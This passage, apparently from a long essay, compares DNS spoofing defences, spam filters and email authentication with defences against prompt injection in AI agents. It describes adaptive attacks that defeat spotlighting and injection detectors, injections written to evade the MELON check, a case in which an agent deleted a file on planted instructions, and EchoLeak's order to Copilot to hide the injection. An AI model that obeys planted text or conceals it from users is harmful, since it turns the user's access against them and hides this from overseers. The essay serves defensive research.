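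Other leaks have been narrower. In July 2025 NLnet Labs fixed a flaw in an optional feature of its Unbound resolver. The feature sends the same question several times at once on behalf of users in different networks, so a forged reply needs to match only one of several IDs. *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026) describes a malicious app that works out the port from inside the victim's machine and passes it to an attacker outside.

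In all these cases, the attacker either learned a number that was supposed to be secret or got several chances to guess it. None of the attacks made a resolver accept a wrong number, so closing the leak made the number as hard to guess as it was designed to be.

### Why these repairs spread

Neither repair requires the other party to cooperate. TCP software has always accepted whatever starting number the other side chooses, and a name server replies to whatever port the question came from. Both repairs came in ordinary software updates, and an operator who installed either one was better protected immediately, even if nobody else installed it.

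Two DNS defences against forged replies depend on name servers as well as resolvers, which has limited their use. DNS cookies add a 64-bit random value to each exchange, which would make guessing impractical, but both the resolver and the name server must support them. Man and colleagues found cookies enabled on only about 5% of the open resolvers they measured. With 0x20 encoding, the resolver randomly capitalises letters in the domain name it asks about, as in eXamPLe.oRg, and checks that the reply copies them. Most name servers do copy them, but enough do not that only two of 16 popular public DNS services used the method by default. Cloudflare had tried it and switched it off.

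Resolvers were slow to adopt even random ports. *Fourteen Years in the Life* (Hilton, Deccio and Davis, 2023) studied queries to one of the 13 root servers, the top of the DNS hierarchy, each year from 2008 to 2021. The share of resolvers without adequate port randomisation took three years to halve. In 2021, 4.4% of resolvers still had none of the four defences the study checked for (random ports, DNSSEC, cookies and 0x20 encoding). Those resolvers account for relatively little traffic, since the busiest resolvers tend to be the best maintained.

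### Random delimiters and spotlighting

Developers of language model applications have tried something similar. They put retrieved text between two markers, called delimiters, and tell the model in the system text not to follow instructions between them. If the delimiters are fixed, an attacker can write the closing one in an email and follow it with text that appears to come from outside the retrieved text. A new random delimiter for each request prevents this, just as a random port stops a forged DNS reply.

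Microsoft researchers developed the idea further in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Besides delimiters, they tried datamarking, which inserts a special symbol throughout the untrusted text, for instance in place of every space. In their experiments with the GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the share of successful attacks from over 50% to under 2%.

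*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked an email assistant that had several defences, including a version of spotlighting that used both methods. The delimiters ended in a random string, and another random string replaced the spaces. The organisers explained how the defence worked but kept the exact delimiters secret. Similarly, a DNS attacker knows how the resolver picks its numbers but not which ones it has picked.

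The low figure from 2024 did not hold for adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts for a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), fixed attacks on spotlighting succeeded in as few as 1% of test scenarios, but attacks refined by automated search succeeded in more than 95%.

A better random string would probably not have helped much, because a model may follow planted text even when it is correctly marked as untrusted, and the attacker then has no need to forge the delimiter. *LTBD* (2026) tested attacks that use the exact delimiters. It trained models to treat four special delimiters as boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, then placed forged copies around the injected instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of attack attempts that succeeded rose from 0.00% to 0.48% with the most effective of five arrangements. Training had included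 the same five arrangements, and the test did not search for new wording, so the result is weak evidence about determined attackers. It still suggests that keeping a delimiter secret matters far less than how the model has learned to treat it, whereas in DNS an attacker who knows the port and the ID only has to reply first.

Google's work on Gemini suggests that spotlighting protects a model more by disrupting injected text than by labelling it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the company inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. When the researchers varied the set-up, they found that the defence worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which made the model less likely to react to it as an instruction. The model must still read the email well enough to summarise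 it, so an attacker can look for wording that works as an instruction despite the disruption.

### Why a model is not like a TCP connection

TCP software refuses to open a connection if the acknowledgement doesn't contain the number it expects, whatever else the packet contains. An attacker cannot improve the odds by writing a more convincing packet, and learns almost nothing from a wrong guess because the next connection has a new number.

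A model makes no such comparison and only tends to treat the delimiter as a boundary, so an attacker can ignore the delimiter and keep improving the injected text. An attacker who can watch the model's responses, or practise on a similar model, learns something from each failed attempt.

Port randomisation also only lowers an attacker's odds, so spotlighting's failures don't by themselves invalidate the comparison. But a 2% success rate against spotlighting is 1 in 50, while a 1 in 655 chance against an unpatched resolver was enough to set off an industry-wide emergency. The agent's position is somewhat better than those numbers imply, because a DNS attacker can run many races a second and an agent may read only a few emails an hour. Still, if each email had an independent 2% chance of success, 35 of them would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are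 not independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

A developer can add spotlighting without anyone else's cooperation, and the same feature helped random ports to spread. It doesn't require retraining the model or changing web pages, and *RAISED* (2026) notes that it needs no second model either. It is an easy way to stop some of the crude injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. *PARSE* (2026) similarly concludes that spotlighting works against injections with an obvious form but doesn't help the model when the planted text imitates the document around it, as the forged mailbox notices in Wu and colleagues' study did.

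## Filtering by content: spam filters and injection detectors

A DNS resolver can check a reply against the query it sent, but most mail is unsolicited, so a mail server usually has no request to check it against. For decades, mail servers also had no reliable way to verify who had written a message. Operators therefore judged mail by the machine that delivered it, the words in it, and how other recipients had reacted to similar messages. Injection detectors likewise judge the text that an agent retrieves by its wording.

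### How mail filters decide

A machine that connects to a mail server reveals its IP address. The sender can falsify everything inside the message, but the address is hard to forge because the sender has to complete a TCP handshake. Blocklists therefore filter by address. From the late 1990s, volunteers and companies published lists of addresses that had sent spam, and a mail server could check each connecting address against them before accepting any mail. Postel had wanted roughly this kind of selective refusal in 1975.

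Spammers moved to other people's infected computers and to disposable domain names. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* counted nearly 20 million domains used in malware, phishing and spam attacks, and found that bulk registration of domains for crime had risen by 177%. A blocklist can include a domain only after someone has seen it used for abuse, so a spammer can use a cheap new domain until it is listed.

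Early content filters looked for keywords. According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), spammers soon evaded them by writing "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". The original words also appeared in legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that filtering on the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. He spent six months adding similar rules, but the last few per cent of spam proved very hard to recognise, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

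Graham then let a program choose the words. It started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones and counted how often each word occurred in both sets. For a word found *b* times in the spam and *g* times in the wanted mail, the score was

*p* = (*b* / number of spams) / (*b* / number of spams + 2*g* / number of wanted messages)

with a minimum of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.99. Doubling *g* makes the filter lean towards letting mail through. A word with 200 occurrences in the spam and 10 in the wanted mail would score 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91.

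For each new message, the program took the fifteen words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them with Bayes' rule, treating each word as independent evidence:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂… / (*p*₁*p*₂… + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…)

It classed anything above 0.9 as spam. In Graham's mail "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence would get

0.97 × 0.99 / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 / 0.9606 ≈ 99.97%

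Innocent words lower the result. The names of some programming languages scored 0.01 because they came up all the time in Graham's ordinary mail. Adding one of them to the message would lower the result to 97%, and adding two would lower it to about 25%.

A spammer could therefore get past the filter by padding a message with innocent words, but they would have to know which words were innocent for that recipient. Partly for this reason, Graham wanted each user to train a separate filter on their own mail. His own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no wanted mail, though he tested it only on his own mail.

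He also proposed a second delete button, for spam, so that users would keep training the filter as they read. Large providers now pool users' spam reports and track how recipients treated earlier mail from the same address or domain, a record known as sender reputation. Since 2024 Gmail has required anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to stay under a set rate of spam reports, a rule announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). According to Leave Me Alone, a company that helps people unsubscribe from mailing lists, Google recommends staying below 0.1% and avoiding 0.3%.

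### What filtering achieved and what it cost

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. The security company bases this figure on its own telemetry, so firms with different customers might get a different one.

Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. In 2023 Kumaran, a Gmail product manager, said it blocked nearly 15 billion messages a day. Google measured both figures itself, and it can only count the spam it knows about. Taken at face value, the figures mean that at most about 15 million bad messages get through each day. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) gives Gmail more than 2.5 billion users, so each would see one roughly every five or six months on average, though many users would probably say they see more.

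Graham hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable, so spammers would stop sending it. Spam is still nearly half of all mail, but filters have kept email usable and are still improving. Google said in 2024 that a language model trained on spam and phishing was blocking 20% more spam than before (9to5Google, *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season*, 2024).

Spam filters sometimes block legitimate mail. Graham thought that for most users, missing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He also noticed that better filters make this problem worse, because people stop checking the spam folder. The MCPmag writer, a journalist, needed to receive press releases, which look a lot like spam. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) collects samples of fraudulent email, and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) says that mail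 systems sometimes stop people from forwarding those samples because the samples look harmful.

The other drawback is dependence on large providers. Pooled reports are most useful to the providers with the most users, and one of Gmail's size can set terms for senders everywhere. Someone who runs a small mail server has few reports to learn from, and mail from a new server starts with no reputation.

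### Detectors for retrieved text

An injection detector is a classifier, usually a much smaller model than the agent, that scores each tool output. If the score is above a threshold, the software withholds the text from the agent or stops the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) calls this the cheapest defence to deploy because the developer doesn't have to change the agent's model. The Microsoft classifier that failed to stop EchoLeak was an injection detector.

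*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for browser agents from the AI search company Perplexity. Developers mark every tool that can return outside text, such as one that opens a web page or reads email. When the agent uses one of these tools, the software splits the raw text into chunks and classifies them in parallel while the agent's model plans its next step. If any chunk looks suspicious, the software blocks the whole page and gives the agent a short notice instead. The notice leaves out details of the attack, because a description of the injected text could itself mislead the model. Borderline cases go to a slower, more capable model.

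The test of BrowseSafe, an injection detector, used 3,680 web pages built to resemble what a real browser agent reads. Some contained injections, and the pages also included harmless features that look like attacks, such as hidden form fields. BrowseSafe found 84.1% of the injections in under a second per page. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 found about 80% at its reasoning settings, but it took more than 20 seconds and often refused to give a verdict, which counted as a detection. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small general-purpose detector, found 22%. The target for BrowseSafe was false alarms on 1% of harmless pages, but the published scores imply about 1.7%.

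BrowseSafe had an advantage because its developers trained it on 11,039 other pages from the same benchmark. They also left certain kinds of page out of training and tested it on those. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose slightly for unfamiliar websites, from 0.905 to 0.935, but fell to 0.863 for unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when the injection was in an unfamiliar part of the page.

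### Good scores on the wrong test

Some detectors from 2026 have better scores. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one, PromptSentinel-X, with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false-alarm rate on a test of 465 records of the same kind as the detector's training data.

Liu's October 2026 study examined how well such scores predict performance inside an agent. Liu ran 15 detectors on the tool outputs of two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo (office work, banking, travel and chat) and τ-bench (customer service). The study also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with injected text. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker and no language model. The table shows six of the detectors. The last three columns give the share of injections each one caught with its threshold set to flag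 1% of harmless text.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default setting | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
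| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so it had been trained on the kinds of emails and tables that BIPIA uses. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught those 53 instructions 52.1% of the time and the other nine 55.8% of the time, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was new.

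Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests. Liu found no attack text that appeared in both its training data and the tests, but its developers had trained it on the same form of input the tests used: instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

False alarms disrupt an agent more than their rate indicates, because a single one can stop a whole task. At its default setting, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. It gave its maximum score to an output that contained little more than the words "Password updated." When a spam filter makes this mistake, the user can still find the message in the spam folder.

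Liu used only fixed attacks from public collections and therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published at USENIX Security in 2026, is the most thorough test of adaptive attacks. Its 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences, including four detectors. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

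In all four kinds of attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some wording, scores how close it came to working, and uses the best attempts to write new ones. Gradient attacks use the model's internal values to calculate which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The human attacks came from a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

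The researchers tested eight of the defences against the search attack, all on AgentDojo. The results below cover seven of them, used to protect agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a retrained version of Meta's Llama model, so it cannot be added to Gemini. Attack success is the share of test scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

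| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
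| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool call, the retrieved text probably caused it. Attackers who knew about this check wrote injections that told the model to behave normally if it was only summarising.

The other five defences did no better. Three of them, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, train the model to resist attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% of scenarios on MetaSecAlign and reached 100% on the other two. RPO adds an optimised passage to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and treats the retrieved text as safe if the model repeats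 it. The attack got past this check every time and made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

People beat every challenge in the contest. The participants and the automated search both tried the same 29 scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. The researchers left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because those designs would rule out the attack in most of the scenarios.

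These conditions favored the attacker, because the search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider would rarely see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its automated attacker much less information. The attacker made six rounds of revisions and learned only how many times each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, it still raised attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28% of test cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success reached only 4.6%.

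The attacks' success also depended on what the user had asked for. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacks that got past PIGuard worked in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action in full, and in 54.2% when the user left it to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An injection in a to-do list can be worded like any other item, which leaves a detector nothing to recognise.

### Where the comparison with spam fails

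Suppose an attacker sends *n* emails, each with a probability *p* of making an agent act on it. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A 1% success rate is realistic for a well-defended agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a contest in which 1.0% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini on low reasoning, protected by PromptGuard. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured 0% to 1% across 21 scenarios, counting only the attacker's first turn. If *p* were ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the chance of at least one success would be 9.5% with 100 emails and 63% with 1,000, about the same as with 100 emails at 1%.

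Assuming independence can make the estimate too high or too low. A detector gives the same text the same score every time, so sending 100 copies of an email that it blocks gives an attacker no better chance than sending one. An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure does better than the formula predicts, while one who has to stop after three emails because the operator has noticed does worse.

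A spammer would be ruined if only the same 1% of messages got through. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best, so a spammer needed about 67,000 deliveries for each response, and a filter that blocks 99% of the messages removes 99% of the income. Each message that gets through wastes only a second or so of its recipient's time. An attacker who wants the contents of one company's mailbox needs only one success and loses almost nothing from the 99 failures.

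Graham also expected filters to hurt spammers by forcing them to write bland messages. Spam has to persuade a person to buy something, and he predicted that spam able to pass a filter would contain little more than a greeting and a link, which would sell badly. An injection loses much less by being bland. One that got past the Protect AI detector was a company policy note saying that anyone who rescheduled a meeting must log the change by deleting a certain file. It read like ordinary office text, and the agent deleted the file.

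Spam filters also learn from recipients who mark messages as spam. An agent's user usually never sees the injected text, and in EchoLeak the text included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it. Because users can't report attacks they don't see, developers have to find new ones through research or from the detector's borderline cases. Graham wanted spam filters to vary from user to user, but injection detectors don't. Many are free to download, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy.

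### What detectors are still good for

Detectors do make attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to 46, and in 29% of scenarios the search never found a working attack. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion and raised the median to 21. The researchers conclude that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude.

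It is less clear how long the extra effort will hold attackers back. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code can read a defence's source code and write attacks tailored to it. An attacker no longer needs much skill to do this. The tailored attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60% across three defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel.

The alerts a detector raises may be the stronger argument for using one. An operator who sees a series of flagged emails from one sender can block the sender or take away the agent's access to the mailbox, which limits *n* in the calculation above. Most experiments leave out this kind of response. The *LLMail-Inject* contest, for example, gave participants feedback on every submission and did not penalise failed attempts.

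The value of alerts depends on how many are false. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of about eight injections per million web pages. On a million pages, a detector that catches 84% of injections and flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about seven true alarms and 10,000 false ones. Nearly half of email messages are spam, so about 99% of the alarms from a spam filter with the same error rates would be correct. Eight per million is a lower bound, and attackers will choose pages and mailboxes that agents read, so the ratio of true to false alarms is probably higher in practice.

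False alarms also accumulate within a single task. Zhang and colleagues note that complex browsing tasks can take hundreds of tool calls. If an agent reads 100 harmless pages, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the same formula gives a 63% chance of at least one interruption, again assuming independence.

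## Proving who sent a message

A content filter guesses from the wording whether a message is hostile. From 2003 onwards, engineers also developed ways to check whether the named sender really sent the message, which SMTP did not verify. The three main checks are SPF, DKIM and DMARC. All three keep their data in DNS, where domain owners could already publish text, and a mail server without them can still exchange mail with most others.

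### One email, three checks

Suppose a bank with the domain bank.example emails a statement to a customer from a server at the IP address 192.0.2.10. The email has a From line that the customer sees. The server also gives a sender address in an SMTP command called MAIL FROM, and other servers report failed deliveries to that address.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) covers MAIL FROM. The bank publishes a line of text in DNS under its own name:

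`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`

The receiving server looks up this record and compares it with the address of the machine that connected. The bank's server is listed, so the message passes. The ending "-all" means every other machine fails, while "~all" would mean other machines are probably not authorised. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) sets no rule for handling a failure, so each receiver decides for itself.

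DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) protects a message's content with a signature. Before sending, the bank's server hashes the body and uses a private key to sign the hash along with selected header lines. It attaches the signature, the signing domain's name and a selector, which is a label for the key it used. If the selector is "nov26", the receiver fetches the public key from nov26._domainkey.bank.example and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the bank's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, 2011) tells receivers to treat a message with a broken signature like one that has none, because rejecting it for that reason alone would disrupt too much legitimate mail.

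Neither check requires the From line to be true. An attacker can use their own domain in MAIL FROM, sign with their own key, and still write the bank's address where the customer will read it. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap. The receiver takes the domain in the From line and looks up another record, at _dmarc.bank.example:

`v=DMARC1; p=reject`

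The message passes if it passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. Most owners use "relaxed" matching, under which news.example.com matches foo.example.com because both belong to example.com. The owner uses the *p* value to ask receivers to give failing messages no special treatment ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). Owners usually start with "none" and spend months reading the reports that receivers send, since a large organisation can easily overlook a server or contractor that sends mail in its name.

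| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the bank, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forged, with the bank's domain in MAIL FROM and the From line | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forged, with the bank's domain only in the From line | Pass, for the attacker's domain | Pass, for the attacker's domain | Fail |
| From the bank, forwarded unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| From a bank employee, through a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
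| From an attacker's own domain with a similar name | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### What forwarding does to the checks

The forwarded message in the table follows an example in RFC 9989, the current DMARC standard, which the IETF published in May 2026. A customer named Jones has given the bank the address jones@alumni.example.edu, and the university forwards everything sent there to Jones's real mailbox. The message reaches that mailbox's server from the university, whose address is not in the bank's SPF record, so SPF fails. Forwarding has not altered the text, so the DKIM signature still verifies, and the message passes DMARC because only one of the two checks has to succeed. With SPF alone it would fail, so the standard forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying only on SPF.

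Mailing lists cause more trouble. Many add a tag to the subject or a footer to the body, so the signed hash no longer matches. The list also puts its own domain in MAIL FROM, so SPF passes, but for a domain that doesn't match the From line. The employee's genuine message therefore fails DMARC just as a forgery would. If the subscribers' servers reject it, the list software may treat their addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them.

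List operators got around this by changing the From line. Mail from bob@example.com may arrive from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, an address at the list's own domain. According to the IETF, all mailing list software has adopted a workaround of this kind in the ten years since large consumer mail systems began publishing "reject" policies. A protection meant to make the From line reliable has thus led lists to replace the author's address.

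RFC 9989 tells receivers not to reject a message solely because of the sender's DMARC policy, and to quarantine it if they have no other evidence. It acknowledges that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that." DMARC had been in use for over a decade when RFC 9989 put it on the IETF's standards track.

### Signing each step of the route

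The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to stop receivers from rejecting legitimate mail because it had been forwarded. Each forwarder checks a message when it arrives, signs a record of the results and passes that record on with the message. A receiver that finds a broken DKIM signature can then see that the mailing list recorded the signature as valid when it received the message.

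ARC's weakness is that a forwarder can sign a false record as easily as a true one. A spammer can run a server that falsely certifies that a message arrived with the bank's valid signature. The receiver therefore has to know which forwarders are honest, but there are too many, and they change too often, for anyone to keep track. Adams and Levine (2026) report in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that even the early adopters fell back on hand-made lists of trusted forwarders. ARC also recorded who had handled a message but not what they had changed. Adams and Levine summarise the experience as "Signatures Are Not Trust" and recommend that operators stop deploying ARC across the open Internet.

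DKIM is also vulnerable to replay, which involves no forgery. A spammer opens an account with a well-regarded mail provider and sends one piece of spam to an address they control, and the provider signs it. The spammer then resends that exact message to millions of people from other machines, and every copy has the provider's valid signature. The copies also pass DMARC, because the signature matches the From line. Crocker described the attack in 2011 and offered only partial remedies. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) explains that the signed part of an email need not show who was meant to receive it, because email allows blind copies. A receiver therefore can't tell a replayed message from a blind copy.

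Their proposed successor to DKIM addresses both problems by having every server on the route sign where the message came from and where it is going next. It was still a draft in November 2026, when Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, set out the details. The statement forwarded to Jones would travel as follows:

1. The bank signs the message together with its own MAIL FROM address and the recipient, jones@alumni.example.edu.
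2. The university adds a signature with its own address and that of Jones's real mailbox. Its domain has to match the recipient in the bank's signature.
3. If the university's server has changed the text, it attaches a "recipe" for undoing the change.
4. The receiver checks that each signature links to the one before, undoes any changes and verifies the bank's signature on the original.

Signatures more than 14 days old fail verification. If a spammer replays a message unchanged, the new recipients' addresses won't be in the last signature. A spammer who adds a new signature as a forwarder reveals their own domain. A large provider can also count copies of the same original that arrive through a forwarder, but this doesn't help a small server that receives only one copy.

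The receiver must still decide how far to trust each forwarder, as with ARC, but it can now base that decision on the changes the forwarder made. The benefits also depend on adoption, because a forwarder without DKIM2 breaks the chain. Gondwana and colleagues expect receivers to rely on rules of thumb until enough software supports it.

DKIM2 would also authenticate bounce messages by allowing them to travel only back along the original email's path. Mail software could then confirm that a real bounce concerned a message the user had sent, which could help against the forged mailbox notices that Wu and colleagues used on email agents. But the agent's software would have to apply this check instead of leaving the model to judge by the wording.

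### What authentication achieved

A domain owner who signs all outgoing mail, keeps a tight SPF record and publishes a "reject" policy can now keep forgeries of that exact domain out of the inbox at any receiver that honours the policy.

Authentication also gives filters a stable name to attach a reputation to. Kitterman notes that domains tend to last longer than IP addresses, so a record of a domain's past behaviour is likely to be more accurate. Authentication protects honest senders too, because a receiver no longer has to blame a domain for spam that others sent in its name.

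But a spammer can register a domain, publish all three records correctly and pass every check. The new domain has no reputation, but the spammer can keep replacing it, as spammers do to evade blocklists. The IETF states that a DMARC pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. DMARC also doesn't cover similar-looking domains or the display name, the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address. And it verifies only the domain, so recipients have to trust a large mail provider to stop one customer from writing as another.

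Many domain owners have also been careless. In *Lazy Gatekeepers*, Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025) scanned 12.8 million domains from January to May 2023, before Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders. Only 56.5% had an SPF record. Among the million most popular domains, 60.2% had one, compared with about 37% in a similar survey in 2014.

Of the SPF records, 2.9% contained errors or rules with no effect. A more common problem was authorising too many addresses, with 34.7% of domains allowing more than 100,000 IP addresses to send mail in their name. An SPF record can include all the addresses in another domain's record, such as a hosting company's, and so authorise machines that the company rents to other people. Anyone who can send from one of those machines passes SPF for the domain, and can also pass DMARC, which accepts a pass from either SPF or DKIM.

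According to the IETF, these records are broad because receivers did little about SPF failures for years, which gave domain owners no reason to be strict. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about faulty records, and two weeks later the operators had corrected 3.3% of those records.

### Agents that sign their requests

Websites have a similar problem with automated visitors. A program that requests a page can falsely identify itself as a well-known company's crawler as easily as an email sender can forge a From line. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, lets the operator of a bot or agent sign its web requests. The operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and the website fetches the key and checks the signature, much as a mail server does with DKIM.

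Agent identity schemes give each agent its own credential, and some also record the user it is acting for. A shop could then admit a known shopping agent and block an anonymous scraper, or trace a fraudulent order to the company that runs the agent. Agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol can similarly use OAuth, a standard for delegating access.

These schemes let a website verify who is visiting, but prompt injection travels from the page to the agent. An agent that follows a planted instruction to buy something still signs its requests correctly, so the shop sees an order from a real customer's agent. If many agents misbehave, their operator's reputation will suffer, which gives the operator an incentive to prevent injections but no means of doing so.

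### Whose words are on the page

An agent can also verify the origin of what it reads. HTTPS already proves that a page came from an online shop's server, but the page may include a customer review. If the shop signed the page, the signature would cover the review too. Email has the same limitation. When a colleague forwards a suspicious message and asks what it means, the colleague's email passes DMARC even though it contains the attacker's words.

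Even when the verified sender wrote every word of a message, they may have no right to what they are asking for. A supplier can send a genuine email that asks for another supplier's prices. A person would usually recognise that the request is improper. Authentication does not stop an agent from complying, which would make it a confused deputy that uses the employee's access for the supplier.

Authentication can still inform a separate decision about how much authority a message has. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines the two. In its example, the origin of a cryptographically signed advertisement is certain, but the advertisement has no authority over what the agent does because the user never asked for it.

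ROPE controls which values an agent can put into a sensitive tool call, such as the payee of a transfer or the recipient of an email. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent goes into use, its developers list the tools that change something or send data out. They mark the sensitive parameters of each tool and set a default rule for where the values may come from.
2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads it and identifies any sources the user named. The router can adjust the rules for this task. It sees the request and the user's account details but none of the retrieved material, so planted text can't influence it.
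3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels each piece of retrieved content by origin. It uses the platform's own data, such as the verified sender of an email, and ignores what the text says.
4. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, a program checks the marked values against the rules and blocks the call if any value fails.

A rule can accept values from the user's request, from a verified source that the user named, or from the user's own records, such as past payments. Suppose that rule *m* accepts the set of origins *A*(*m*), and that *C*ₜ(*a*) is all the text from origin *a* that has arrived before step *t*. The permitted values are then

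Admₜ(*m*) = { *v* : *v* occurs whole in some text in *C*ₜ(*a*), for some *a* in *A*(*m*) }

"Whole" means that the value can't be a fragment of a longer name. A trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not permit evil.com.

In one test task, the user asks the agent to download a document that Lily linked to in an email, summarise it, and email her the summary. The router identifies Lily as a source, so the agent can use the address in her verified email. An attacker can claim to be Lily in an email and give a new address, but the program refuses that address because the email comes from the attacker's own account. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text cannot change the decision on a given value if the origin labels are accurate. Rewording may still change which calls the agent attempts.

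Web pages and files get stricter treatment. Because anyone may have written part of a page, the software treats the whole page as untrusted unless it can trace all of it to a verified identity, even if the user named the page. This rule keeps the software from taking sensitive values from the planted review, but also from the shop's own text.

### How well origin rules work

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks involving code repositories, shopping and everyday errands. They also replaced the router with fixed rules to see how much it contributed. The results below are for agents running GPT-4o-mini under a standard fixed attack. Each test case pairs a task with an injection, and attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. Both columns are averages over the three groups of tasks.

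| Sources accepted for sensitive values | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Anything the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| Chosen for each task by the router (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Default rules, the same for every task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
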